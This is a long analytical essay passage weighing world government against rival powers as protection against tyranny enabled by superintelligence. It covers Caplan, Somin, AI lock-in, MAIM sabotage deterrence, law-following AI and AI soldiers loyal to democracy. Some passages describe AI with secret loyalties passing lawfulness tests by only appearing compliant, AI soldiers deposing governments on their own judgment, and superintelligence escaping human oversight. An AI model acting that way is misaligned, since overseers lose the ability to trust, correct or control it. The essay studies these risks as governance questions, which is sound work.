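The economist Bryan Caplan gave the argument its best-known modern form. Caplan (2008) explains in *The totalitarian threat* that the governments of Hitler, Stalin and Mao needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power. They used most of it to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants. A ruler whose machines kept him safe from rebellion might therefore still terrorise his subjects if he wanted to remake them.

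Caplan asks whether these regimes were bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky. In extracts from the chapter on Econlib (2005), he points out that foreign armies ended Hitler's rule after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China moved towards a market economy after Mao died. To last, a totalitarian regime has to find successors as committed as its founder. It could try to preserve their commitment by keeping them ignorant of freer countries, but then it would fall dangerously far behind those countries.

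A totalitarian world state would not face this dilemma, because it would have no foreign enemies to defeat it, no richer neighbours to tempt its future leaders, and no rivals to fall behind. Caplan concluded that the great political danger was movement towards world government and the great technological danger was anything that made succession easier.

North Korea is a partial counterexample. The Kim family has passed on power twice, in 1994 and 2011, next door to a much richer and freer South Korea. So a regime can solve the succession problem without ruling the world, although North Korea's isolation has made it poor, as Caplan's theory predicts.

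Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years, and then last for at least a thousand, at 5%. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* quotes the conditions he attached:

| If, over the next thousand years... | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| the number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| parents can freely use cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality | 3% |
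| governments extensively regulate that screening | 10% |
| the number of countries falls to one | 25% |

The last figure is 250 times the first, but the 25% includes the possibility that the number of countries falls to one because a totalitarian state conquers all the others. The risk from a federation that democracies founded peacefully could be much lower. His figures also imply that he thought the number of countries had at most a 20% chance of falling to one, because 25% of any higher chance would exceed his total of 5%.

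AI also narrows the difference in risk between a world government and many separate countries. A dictator with his own superintelligence could keep his successors ignorant of the outside world without falling behind it, because machines would do the research. He could also use the superintelligence to conquer countries that had never agreed to unite. Caplan's estimate of the risk in a divided world now looks too low, whether or not his estimate for a united one is right.

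He made these guesses in 2008, but wrote on Econlib that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility. He advised people who want countries to unite against some threat to humanity to consider whether uniting is the greater threat. An earlier version of 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* explains that he worries about such appeals because, in his view, fascists and communists both believed the world faced a grave danger that could be overcome only by great sacrifices under total control. The case for a world authority over AI also starts from a grave danger.

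80,000 Hours roughly estimates that, over about the next century, there is a 25% chance that technology will make permanent totalitarian rule possible, a 25% chance that somebody will then attempt it, and a 5% chance that the attempt will succeed. Multiplied together, these give an overall chance of about 0.3%. The 5% is low partly because other countries would resist, and under a world government there would be no other countries. If their absence raised the 5% to 50%, the overall chance would be about 3%. 80,000 Hours still thinks that strong international institutions might be necessary, and says it isn't sure how to weigh the two dangers.

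### Nowhere else to go

The legal scholar Ilya Somin, writing for the Cato Institute, opposes world government because people would have nowhere to go if it became oppressive. He values what he calls "foot voting", the freedom to leave a badly governed country for a better one, and supports nearly open borders for the same reason. A single ballot almost never decides an election, so most voters sensibly spend little time studying politics. Emigrants have more reason to learn about the countries they might move to, because their choice will certainly affect their own lives.

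Somin also expects voters to know even less about a world government than about their own. Many Americans can't name the three branches of their federal government, and in a world democracy they would have to judge policies for Africa and China as well. Dahl also doubted that voters could control such distant institutions. Somin adds that voters' ignorance would help an authoritarian movement take over.

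Emigration can rescue the people who leave, and it can also restrain their ruler, who loses their work and taxes. Superintelligence would mostly remove that restraint, since machines could do the work. Being able to escape would still matter a great deal. About three million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, but they needed a free country to go to that East Germany couldn't conquer. If one state with superintelligence could dominate all the others, people would lose that refuge even without a world government.

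Somin imagines a democratic world government with a 1% chance each year of turning into a dictatorship. Over a century, the chance that it does so is about 63%. Somin gives 37%, but that is the chance that it stays democratic the whole time (0.99¹⁰⁰). He thinks the yearly risk might well be higher than 1%, because most of the world's people have little or no experience of stable democracy. But he distinguishes dictatorship from totalitarianism, and guesses that even if a world government existed, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be far below 50%.

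He also warns that as global institutions become stronger and more centralised, they may turn into a world state in all but name, and that voters are less likely to notice this. An AI inspectorate that gradually acquired its own data centres and armed force would be an example.

### How a regime could last indefinitely

Both weaknesses that Caplan identified could disappear if AI enforced a ruler's wishes after his death. *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how an institution run by AI might keep the same goals for millions or even trillions of years. 80,000 Hours calls the paper the most extensive discussion of the question it has seen.

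Human institutions change partly because each generation reads its founders' words differently, but a computer can store an AI's goals exactly and correct any errors. Suppose it keeps three copies, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of having a particular digit wrong. If the computer uses the digit that at least two copies share, it will be wrong only about three times in a trillion.

Written rules never cover every situation, so the institution would also need somebody to interpret them. It could store the original AI, start up a copy whenever a new question arose, and delete that copy after it answered, so that no copy would run long enough for its views to change. The AI systems that did the daily work would not age, and the institution could replace any of them with an identical system, so it would never face a succession crisis.

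To last that long, the institution would also have to defeat anyone who tried to overthrow it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it could if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. A peaceful agreement to found a world government could therefore lead to lock-in, just as a conquest could.

They claim that this would be possible, not that it is likely, and they assume that alignment works. If it worked only approximately, the AI's behaviour might drift in ways nobody chose. The ruler might also hesitate to fix his goals for ever, in case he later changed his mind. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the weakest parts of his own argument that this century could be the most important in history. He had relied partly on informal notes by Riedel. The full report gives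 the lock-in argument a firmer technical basis, but we can't learn from it how many rulers would want to lock anything in.

The same technology could permanently protect a good constitution, provided that later generations could amend it in some way that a would-be dictator couldn't use.

### One authority against five powers

Suppose five powers each have a superintelligence, and each power has a 1% chance every year of being permanently captured by an ill-intentioned ruler. Alternatively, a single world authority has the only superintelligence and runs the same 1% annual risk. Over fifty years, the chance that at least one of the five powers is captured is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%. The chance that all five are captured is about 1%. The chance that the world authority is captured is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

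If one captured power can dominate the rest, an ill-intentioned ruler ends up controlling the whole world 92% of the time with five powers and 39% of the time with one world authority. If even one free power can hold out against the other four, the risk with five powers falls to 1%, which makes the single authority about forty times as dangerous.

In the cases in between, it takes two, three or four captured powers to overwhelm the others. The last column of this table gives the yearly risk of capture at which a world authority would be exactly as dangerous as the five powers.

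| Captured powers needed to dominate the rest | Chance of this within 50 years | Equally dangerous yearly risk for a world authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 65% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 31% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 8% | 0.17% |
| 5 (all captured) | 1% | 0.02% |

At a 1% yearly risk, the authority is safer if two captured powers are enough, but more dangerous if three are needed. The table is based on the assumption that captured powers work together. Dictators often don't, as when Hitler broke his pact with Stalin and invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, so more captured powers might be needed.

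Nobody knows which row describes superintelligence. If the first and last rows are the only possibilities, a world authority with a 1% yearly risk is the safer choice when the chance that one captured power could dominate the rest is above about 42%. If the authority's own risk is 2% a year, that threshold rises to 69%, and if it is 0.5%, it falls to 23%. People who expect superintelligence to arrive suddenly and favour attackers will probably put the chance above all three thresholds, while those who expect gradual progress and working deterrence, which the next section examines, will probably put it below them.

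Caplan's figures would make the authority look much safer than any of this suggests, but they cover only totalitarian regimes that last a thousand years, and he wasn't thinking of an authority with an obedient superintelligence. His 25%, spread evenly over a thousand years, comes to about 0.03% a year, or 1.4% over fifty years, which is hardly worse than the risk from five powers that can contain one another.

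Counting only the loss of the whole world also ignores the people in the powers that are captured. If the five powers have equal populations and contain one another, the average share of humanity living under a captured government after fifty years is 39%, the same as under a single authority. But with five powers, it is nearly certain that some people will suffer permanent tyranny and very unlikely that everybody will.

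This is still a good reason to prefer five powers if they can contain one another. Losing all five would be more than five times as bad as losing one, because the powers that stayed free could take in refugees, might eventually find a way to help the people left behind, and would preserve a decent future for at least part of humanity.

### Are the five risks independent?

The 1% chance of losing all five is right only if the capture of one power doesn't make the capture of another more likely, which is doubtful. All five armies might use the same company's AI, with the same secret loyalty. An economic crisis could help extremists in several countries at once. A ruler who had captured one power might use its superintelligence to subvert elections in the others.

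Suppose half of each power's yearly risk comes from a common cause that would bring down all five together, and the other half is independent of the others. The chance of losing at least one within fifty years falls from 92% to 78%, but the chance of losing all five rises from 1% to 22%. If the whole risk came from a common cause, both figures would be 39%, and five powers would be exactly as safe as one authority. Diversity among the powers' AI suppliers, political parties and news media therefore matters more than the number of powers.

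One country's fall can also make others less likely to fall, because voters and officials elsewhere might guard their own institutions more carefully. For example, many democracies became more wary of communist parties after the 1948 coup in Czechoslovakia.

The calculation also understates the risk from the five powers, because it starts with decent rulers in all of them. China, the most likely second holder of superintelligence, already has a leader whom no court or election can remove. People dispute whether he is ill-intentioned, but his successor's character would depend on a small group of party officials. Competition also pushes governments to drop safeguards, so five racing powers might each run a yearly risk well above 1%, and an authority that stopped the race would reduce that risk.

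A world authority might be most vulnerable to capture when it is founded, because its rules are new and the strongest founding government still houses most of the computers. If the chance of capture were 10% at the start and 0.2% a year after that, the total risk over fifty years would be about 19%. The founders might therefore do more good by dispersing the computers before the authority begins than by perfecting its later elections.

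### Can a world government stay limited?

Defenders of world government say its yearly risk depends on its design. In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that a free people must avoid both anarchy, in which nothing restrains states from attacking one another, and hierarchy, in which one ruler stands above everybody. He thinks a union of states that bind one another can avoid both. His main example is the United States between the adoption of its constitution and the Civil War. In that period, the states gave up war among themselves without creating a central government that could crush them. He thinks nuclear weapons give the whole world a reason to adopt similar restraints.

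James Madison counted on state militias, as well as the Constitution, to restrain the American federal government. In 1788, he estimated that it could support an army of at most 25,000 or 30,000 men. If it turned tyrannical, nearly half a million armed citizens in the militias would oppose it, outnumbering its army by at least sixteen to one. A world authority with the only superintelligence would be stronger than its members, so its constitution would lack that physical support.

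Deudney's example also ended in a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people, partly because the constitution hadn't settled whether a state could leave. The federal government then grew, as Somin warns central governments do, from spending about 3% of national income a century ago to more than 20% now. But a more centralised government is not necessarily a tyranny, and Americans have voted out many presidents since the Civil War.

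A world authority might be safer if its mandate were only to ban dangerous AI, for example by registering chips and shutting down illegal data centres. Somebody who captured such an inspectorate would gain a lot of secret information and the power to cripple other countries' AI, but no robot army. If the authority had its own superintelligence, whoever captured it could use that superintelligence to acquire any other powers the charter withheld. The tyranny argument is therefore much stronger against an authority that runs a superintelligence than against an inspectorate. However, an inspectorate might be helpless against a government that had already built a superintelligence in secret.

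Koenig-Archibugi, in *The Universal Republic*, gives the most direct reply to Kant and Caplan. He argues that a democratic world state is achievable and could last without becoming despotic. He uses data political scientists use to study national democracies, including records of political regimes since 1800 and measures of ethnic division, income and education. Comparing countries can show whether democracy has survived in places that share the world's supposed disadvantages, which makes it more informative than abstract arguments about world government.

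Poverty is one risk to a democracy's survival. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in *Modernization* (1997) that democracies with an income per person below $1,000, in 1985 prices, had an expected life of about eight years, or a yearly risk of collapse of about 12%. No democracy with an income above $6,055 had ever collapsed. That threshold is roughly $18,000 today, somewhat below the world's average income, so on this measure a world democracy would have a fair chance of surviving. But democracy has since broken down in Turkey and Thailand at higher incomes, and the world average conceals a gap between rich and poor wider than in almost any country.

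The effects of size and diversity are harder to judge because so few countries come close to the world in either. India, the counterexample to Dahl's argument about size, stayed democratic for much longer than Przeworski and Limongi would have expected of such a poor country. But V-Dem no longer counts it as a democracy, although its ruling party lost its majority in the 2024 election. India also had rivals and neighbours throughout, and no country's record shows how a democracy behaves with nobody outside it.

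Herb Kahler, a reader who commented on Caplan's extracts on Econlib, argued that a would-be world despot would lack the excuse dictators usually rely on, a foreign enemy. That would help somewhat, but dictators have also invented enemies at home, and an authority over AI would always have suspects because it could never be sure that nobody was hiding a data centre.

Another reader asked Kahler why officials would respect a world constitution when governments already ignore the ones they have. Part of the answer is to divide command. Suppose five separate bodies hold keys to the authority's AI, any three of them can command it, and each has a 1% yearly chance of capture. If a captured body stays captured, a ruler has a 31% chance of getting three within fifty years. An undivided authority with the same yearly risk would have a 39% chance of capture over that period, so division alone achieves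 very little in this case.

The risk falls sharply if voters, courts or the remaining bodies can replace a captured body before the end of the year, because a ruler would then have to capture three in the same year. The chance of that is about one in 100,000 each year, or 0.05% over fifty years. Elections and courts provide regular replacement, which is a strong reason for a world authority to be democratic. Replacement works only if the AI refuses to help a captured body stay in place and the five bodies are separate. A ruler who corrupted an AI adviser that all five relied on might capture three at once. If the chance of such an event were 0.1% a year, the authority's risk over fifty years would be about 5%, which is far below 39% but about five times the chance of losing all five independent powers.

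## Could anything else stop rulers from misusing superintelligence?

Democratic government, national or worldwide, is needed to prevent misuse only if every substitute fails. People have proposed at least four substitutes. Rival powers could threaten to sabotage one another's projects. Companies or governments could spread AI so widely that no ruler had much more of it than anybody else. Developers could build AI that refuses to help a usurper. Or governments could agree to ban building superintelligence.

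### Threatening to sabotage rival projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a balance between powers called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Under MAIM, if one state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals disable the project before it succeeds. If every government expects this, perhaps none will try.

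In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja's main example of what would justify an attack is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their own successors without human researchers. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a rival could begin with cyberattacks, then secretly corrupt the model, and finally destroy data centres or cut off the supply of chips. Hendrycks and Khoja think all this is feasible today because the largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide underground, most laboratories have poor security, and the best chips come from a fragile supply chain.

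States have sabotaged dangerous projects before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and later cyberattacks on Iran's and North Korea's. But the Allies were already at war with Germany, and Iran and North Korea were far weaker than the states that attacked them. These cases are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if China bombed a data centre in Texas.

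MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence because it doesn't rely on retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to show how retaliation keeps the nuclear peace. Let *π* be the probability that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons, *D* the damage if it fails, and *I* the cost of acting. A first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*.

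If *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, the prize must be worth more than about 12 to justify a first strike that works 90% of the time, and more than 10,000 to justify one that works 1% of the time. Submarines that can survive an attack keep *π*, the chance that a first strike works, close to zero, so each side can safely wait. Waiting is dangerous in a race to build superintelligence, because a state that loses may have nothing left to retaliate with, and everybody suffers if the winner loses control of its AI. Any deterrent therefore has to work before the race ends.

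*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) evaluates MAIM for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. One of its objections, which Hendrycks and Khoja answer, is that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged. For example, if winning is worth 100, the project costs 5, and rivals have a 90% chance of stopping it, the state can expect 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5 from trying and nothing from holding back, so it tries.

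Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would make the project more expensive, since the state would have to protect it, and that extensive protection would reveal the state's intentions. In the example, spending an extra 6 on protection would turn the expected gain of 5 into a loss of 1, unless the protection also made sabotage less likely to succeed. A penalty of 10 for being caught would reduce the expected gain from 5 to −4. MAIM could still work despite the objection, but rivals would have to either stop nearly every project or punish the ones they stop.

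### Could rivals see one another clearly enough?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes the more serious objection that better algorithms could matter just as much as chips and data centres but are much harder for spies to detect. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that it had built cheaply. A government might miss such a breakthrough and respond too late, or mistake an ordinary data centre for a superintelligence project and start a war.

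Suppose the United States and China each have a 1% chance every month of wrongly concluding that the other is about to succeed. The chance that at least one makes this mistake within five years is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70%. A mistaken government might ask questions before attacking, but it would know that its rival was making similar calculations and might attack first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that a weaker state that fears losing ground might let AI decide when to launch its nuclear weapons.

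Hendrycks and Khoja say that these dangers come from the race itself, and that MAIM would reduce them by getting rivals to discuss limits and accept inspections. They are partly right, because governments would spy on one another and fear a breakthrough even without MAIM. But if governments come to regard sabotage as legitimate, a false alarm is more likely to lead to an attack.

Better security could make the situation worse. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if projects became resistant to spies and hackers, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. But laboratories need that security to keep terrorists and thieves from stealing their models.

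Wildeford also criticizes MAIM in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he and Oscar Delaney doubt that either the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage, since the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated research could quickly turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. If Wildeford and Delaney are right, MAIM might fail, but there would also be less need for it.

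Other strategies rely less on threats. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against new AI weapons, whoever leads in AI. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Baum and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite of MAIM's threat. States would threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacks essential AI infrastructure, so that rival AI powers can coexist. Several rulers would then have powerful AI, whereas MAIM aims to keep any of them from having superintelligence.

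Coexistence depends on whether nuclear weapons would still deter a state with superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect these weapons even against superintelligence. If he is right, the second power to build superintelligence might still be safe from the first.

The economist Kaushik Basu supports the idea of a balance by pointing out in Mint that the only country to use atomic bombs in war did so while it alone had them. Restraint took hold, he notes, after others acquired them. But the United States didn't use the bomb again during the rest of its monopoly. It also didn't use nuclear weapons against North Vietnam, which had none of its own but did have Soviet and Chinese support. Fear of retaliation was probably important, but moral and political restraint seems to have mattered too.

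A balance of power would mainly protect the powers in it. In 1939, Hitler and Stalin deterred each other well enough to agree on dividing Poland. A ruler could also use AI to oppress his own people without alarming his rivals, as long as the AI was too weak to threaten those rivals.

### Giving AI to everyone

A usurper would have less advantage if his opponents had AI as good as his. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued in 2024 that releasing AI models for anyone to run would help keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Citizens, newspapers and opposition parties could then use AI to expose propaganda, defend their computers and organise resistance.

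Public models could act as a check only if they were nearly as good as the best private ones. According to *My takeaways from AI 2027* (Alexander 2025), public models would lag too far behind to do this if superintelligence arrived quickly. The public would also need enough computers and a way to act together, as would the weaker projects in a balance among rivals.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest distributing computing power by giving every citizen a key to a share of it. If 100 million citizens each held a key to an equal share of a country's chips, a president who wanted to use 60% of them would need the help of 60 million people, so selectorate theory's winning coalition would again be very large. But he could buy or demand people's keys, or send guards into the data centres and have engineers replace the locks. The system would work only if the chips were very hard to alter and somebody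 could stop him from trying.

Distributing command of an army would be harder still. Autonomous weapons could in principle wait until most voters had approved an order with their own keys, but voters couldn't approve one fast enough to stop incoming missiles. A few people would have to command the weapons when quick decisions were needed, and those people could conspire.

Wide distribution also gives more people the means to commit terrible crimes. If a million people had AI capable of designing a deadly virus, and each year each of them had a one-in-a-million chance of releasing one, the annual chance of at least one release would be about 63%. A defender with the same AI can find and repair weaknesses in software, but a vaccine designed in a day still takes time to make and deliver. A deadly attack might also persuade voters to give one authority the exclusive control that distribution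 was supposed to prevent.

Basu thinks the super-rich could use AI to establish a worldwide dictatorship, and proposes a special tax on their fortunes, with the proceeds going to people below a certain income. The tax would weaken company heads who might rival the state, but only a government strong enough to tax them could collect it, and it wouldn't restrain whoever ran that government.

### AI that obeys the law before its owner

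In *Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that government AI should refuse illegal orders. They call AI that would obey such orders "AI henchmen". *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that their proposal builds on the law of agency, under which people who act for an employer still have their own duty to obey the law.

An article in Lawfare illustrates the danger with an example from Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in a 2024 case about presidential immunity. A president orders elite soldiers to assassinate a political rival. Even if he can't be prosecuted, the soldiers have a legal duty to refuse and could go to prison for obeying. Another Lawfare article adds that officials have their own moral and political commitments, and that the law protects their jobs if they refuse to break it. AI has none of these reasons to refuse unless its developers build them in.

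Governments could try to punish AI that breaks the law. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) discusses taking away its assets, banning it from certain activities, altering it or destroying it. These measures would be hard to design, and they would probably fail against a superintelligence whose owner protected it. The alternative is AI with what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called an internal point of view, which means treating a law as a reason to act whether or not anybody would punish you for ignoring it. Such AI might also respect the spirit of a law. For example, if a law banned soldiers from policing cities, the AI might refuse to send them even after a president renamed them "security advisers".

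It is difficult to know whether an AI really has this attitude. *The Law-Following AI Framework* warns that tests might reward AI for only appearing lawful, and an AI with a secret loyalty would have a strong reason to pass them. The laws might also be inadequate. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that some actions are harmless when people do them but damaging at superhuman speed or scale. For example, a police officer may be free to read what one citizen posts publicly, but AI that read every citizen's posts every day could create a surveillance state without breaking any law.

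In a dictatorship, an AI that obeys the law may just be obeying the dictator. In other countries, a ruler who can't make AI break the law can try to change the law. In March 1933, the German parliament voted by more than two-thirds to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it. His government had already arrested or driven out the Communist members, and stormtroopers stood in the hall. An AI that read the law very literally would have accepted the vote and then enforced whatever Hitler decreed. A better AI would have had to judge the vote invalid, which requires a view about what makes a law legitimate.

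### Rules written by developers

Some developers already try to give their models such views. Anthropic's constitution for Claude tells the model to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. OpenAI's published rules also forbid its models from helping with mass surveillance. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, an OpenAI employee gives his own opinion that harm to democracy is one of AI's most important risks and gets too little attention.

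If these rules worked, a ruler couldn't use the company's AI for a coup, even in a country with weak courts. The rules would also be in place before any ruler asked for help. But companies write the rules and can change them. Anthropic's constitution covers its general models, but the company has said some specialised models don't fully fit it. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests what could happen to a supplier that insists on such limits. A government could also build its own model, or take one from a company and retrain it.

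### AI soldiers loyal to democracy

Some people would go further and make AI soldiers loyal to democracy itself, so that no official could order them to end it. Dividing command among officials doesn't fully solve the problem. If the president, the speaker of the legislature and the top generals all had to approve an order, they could still agree to rule as a group. Democracies today rely partly on soldiers who believe in democracy and would refuse to help. AI soldiers loyal to democracy would preserve that protection.

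AI soldiers could overthrow an elected government because they sincerely thought it was undemocratic, much as human soldiers did in Turkey. Turkish officers long saw themselves as guardians of the republic that Kemal Atatürk founded. In 1960, they overthrew an elected government that had been restricting the press and the opposition, and the new regime hanged the prime minister. Turkey held elections again in 1961, but the army removed more governments over the following decades.

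AI that can refuse orders but never acts on its own would be safer. An army of such AI could refuse to arrest the opposition but couldn't arrest the president on its own initiative. But refusal isn't always neutral. If two candidates both claimed to have won an election, the army would have to choose whose orders to accept, and its choice would probably decide who governed. Courts could settle the dispute if the AI trusted them, which would make the courts' independence more important.

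Somebody also has to define democracy for the AI. If a president could change the definition alone, he would control the AI army, and if nobody could change it, any mistakes would be permanent. A compromise would be to amend the definition the way some countries amend their constitutions. Sweden requires two votes of parliament with a general election between them, so voters can remove members who supported a bad change before the second vote. AI soldiers would also have to be built so that engineers couldn't install a change before that vote. This procedure would need real elections, a working parliament and honest engineers, so the AI could support them but couldn't replace them.

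### Would this already be rule by AI?

One view is that creating an army of AIs loyal to democracy already hands them power, because the government would last only as long as they supported it. Human soldiers have similar power, but they retire, disagree and live among the people they protect. AI soldiers might all be copies of one model, so a single flaw in its idea of democracy could affect the whole army.

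Others would accept AI in higher positions. If AI soldiers were honest and public-spirited while politicians manipulated voters with AI propaganda, people might prefer to elect an AI president. Supporters see government as a service and think people should choose whoever provides it best. A milder version would give each voter an AI representative that learned the voter's opinions and negotiated with the others. Voters could still overrule their representatives, so this would be closer to direct democracy than to rule by AI.

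Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers a cautious form of rule by AI. A superintelligence has authority over one field, such as checking compliance with treaties. It tries to do its job, people can suspend or dismiss it, and its mandate expires unless they renew it. Rost judges this arrangement by six tests and finds that four of them raise problems that come from the AI's superiority itself:

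- Legitimacy. Citizens may be unable to follow the AI's reasons, even if they can inspect everything it does.
- Non-domination. The AI would be able to interfere in people's lives as it pleased, whether or not it ever did.
- Limited scope. Legislatures would keep giving it new tasks because it did the old ones so well, and a crisis might lead it to exceed its mandate.
- Resilience. A single AI would be a single point of failure.

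Rost thinks better institutions might solve the last two problems, for example by having several AI systems check one another. Solving the first two would require new political theory. The remaining tests, accountability and whether people can correct the AI, depend partly on technical progress.

He also says the usual checks might fail together, because they all depend on overseers who can evaluate performance for themselves. A central bank can be secretive and still be accountable, because legislators can question its governor, compare inflation with the target and replace the governor. Legislators might be unable to understand a superintelligence's answers, judge its results or enforce its dismissal.

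A critic could object that Rost's tests come from democratic theory, so rule by AI was bound to fail them. He replies that the tests give mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks mostly pass the test of accountability, while a secret algorithm used in criminal sentencing partly fails the test of legitimacy. These results show that the tests can tell human institutions apart, but they don't show that any superintelligence could pass them all. Someone who cared only about good results might also reject the test of legitimacy.

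However, the failure of oversight matters for preventing misuse, whatever one thinks of democratic theory. Rost assumes that the AI tries to do its job, but if a ruler had secretly altered it, the people relying on it might be unable to tell. Rule by AI would therefore protect against misuse only if its makers were trustworthy and nobody could later tamper with it. It would also make control of the AI's training much more important.

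### Not building superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce dangers from powerful technologies, published a statement in favour of a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports building it. According to Rost, more than 133,000 people have signed the statement. In September 2026, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the UK, the same month as Sanders and Casar's bill in the United States.

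The statement's conditions for ending the ban don't limit who would control superintelligence. A popular leader with a safe, obedient system might satisfy both and still be dangerous. A ban intended to prevent misuse should also stay in place until there are safeguards against misuse by the people in command.

Aguirre (2025) gives a more detailed plan in *Keep the Future Human*. He would have governments measure the computing power that companies use for AI, and cap how much anyone may use to train or run a system. Developers of the most dangerous AI would be legally liable for any harm it caused, even if they had been careful. He would ban AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, but encourage tools that lack at least one of these. For example, a company could build a system that is superhuman at designing medicines but can't run an army.

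Aguirre's plan would protect against misuse better than a ban on superintelligence alone. Such a ban would still allow AI that was only as good as people, and a ruler might be able to use that to automate his army and civil service. The plan's limits on running AI would also reduce how many machine workers he could have. But they wouldn't stop the surveillance that governments already carry out, and a ruler could exempt himself from his own country's limits.

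### Can a treaty enforce a ban?

Basu thinks a ban faces a prisoner's dilemma, and Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that rivals would accept a halt unless they could detect and stop violations. In 1975, the Soviet Union ratified a treaty banning biological weapons, yet it secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop them. The treaty had no inspectors, and Russia's president admitted the violation only in 1992.

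Aguirre proposes enforcing limits through the few companies that make advanced chips and through controls built into the chips themselves. International agreements would follow, based on each country's own interests. Inspections would help by raising the chance of stopping a secret project. In the earlier example, where winning is worth 100 and the project costs 5, a state with a 90% chance of being stopped would still try. If inspections raised that chance above 95%, it wouldn't, even without a penalty.

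States could enforce a ban on superintelligence themselves, by using sanctions or sabotage against anyone who broke it. They wouldn't need an authority stronger than all of them, because none of them would have superintelligence yet. The United States and China, for example, could still hurt each other badly, as they can today. A ban is therefore easier for sovereign states to enforce than rules about how a state may use a superintelligence it already has.

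Members of a ban on superintelligence would have to detect a secret project before its owner became strong enough to ignore them. A ban with a 3% chance of failing each year would have only about an even chance of lasting 23 years. As better algorithms made secret projects smaller, inspectors would have to search more places to keep that risk from growing, and some states would refuse to let them in. That would revive the case for a world authority, possibly one with more intrusive powers than its supporters want today.

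### Which alternatives still need democracy?

The alternatives differ in whom they restrain and in how much they depend on free elections, courts and legislatures.

| Alternative | Against a foreign conqueror | Against a ruler at home | Need for democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of sabotage | Strong if rivals notice his project in time | Only prevents him from getting superintelligence | Low, since dictatorships can take part |
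| Wide distribution of AI | Useful if defence keeps up with attack | Useful until he takes the computers | High, since somebody must stop him from taking them |
| AI that follows the law | Depends on whether the law forbids his war | Strong while the law still limits him | High, since he must not control the law |
| AI soldiers loyal to democracy | Weak if his voters support the war | Strong if their values are right and he can't change them | High, since people must define and correct those values |
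| Ban on superintelligence | Strong while states enforce it | Doesn't stop him from using weaker AI | Moderate, since journalists and whistleblowers can expose cheating |

The most plausible substitute for a democratic world government is a ban on superintelligence that states enforce by inspection and threats of sabotage. Dictatorships could join it, and nobody would have to found a world parliament. The ban might fail, but so might a world government, and governments could agree on a ban sooner. Even a temporary ban would be useful if people used the time to develop better safeguards.

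None of the alternatives works nearly as well as national democracy. Foreign powers have little reason to protect another country's citizens, and a ruler who controls the law, the computers and the engineers can undo most protections at home. AI soldiers loyal to democracy might hold out against him after every human institution had failed, but only people he couldn't dismiss could ensure that loyalty in the first place.
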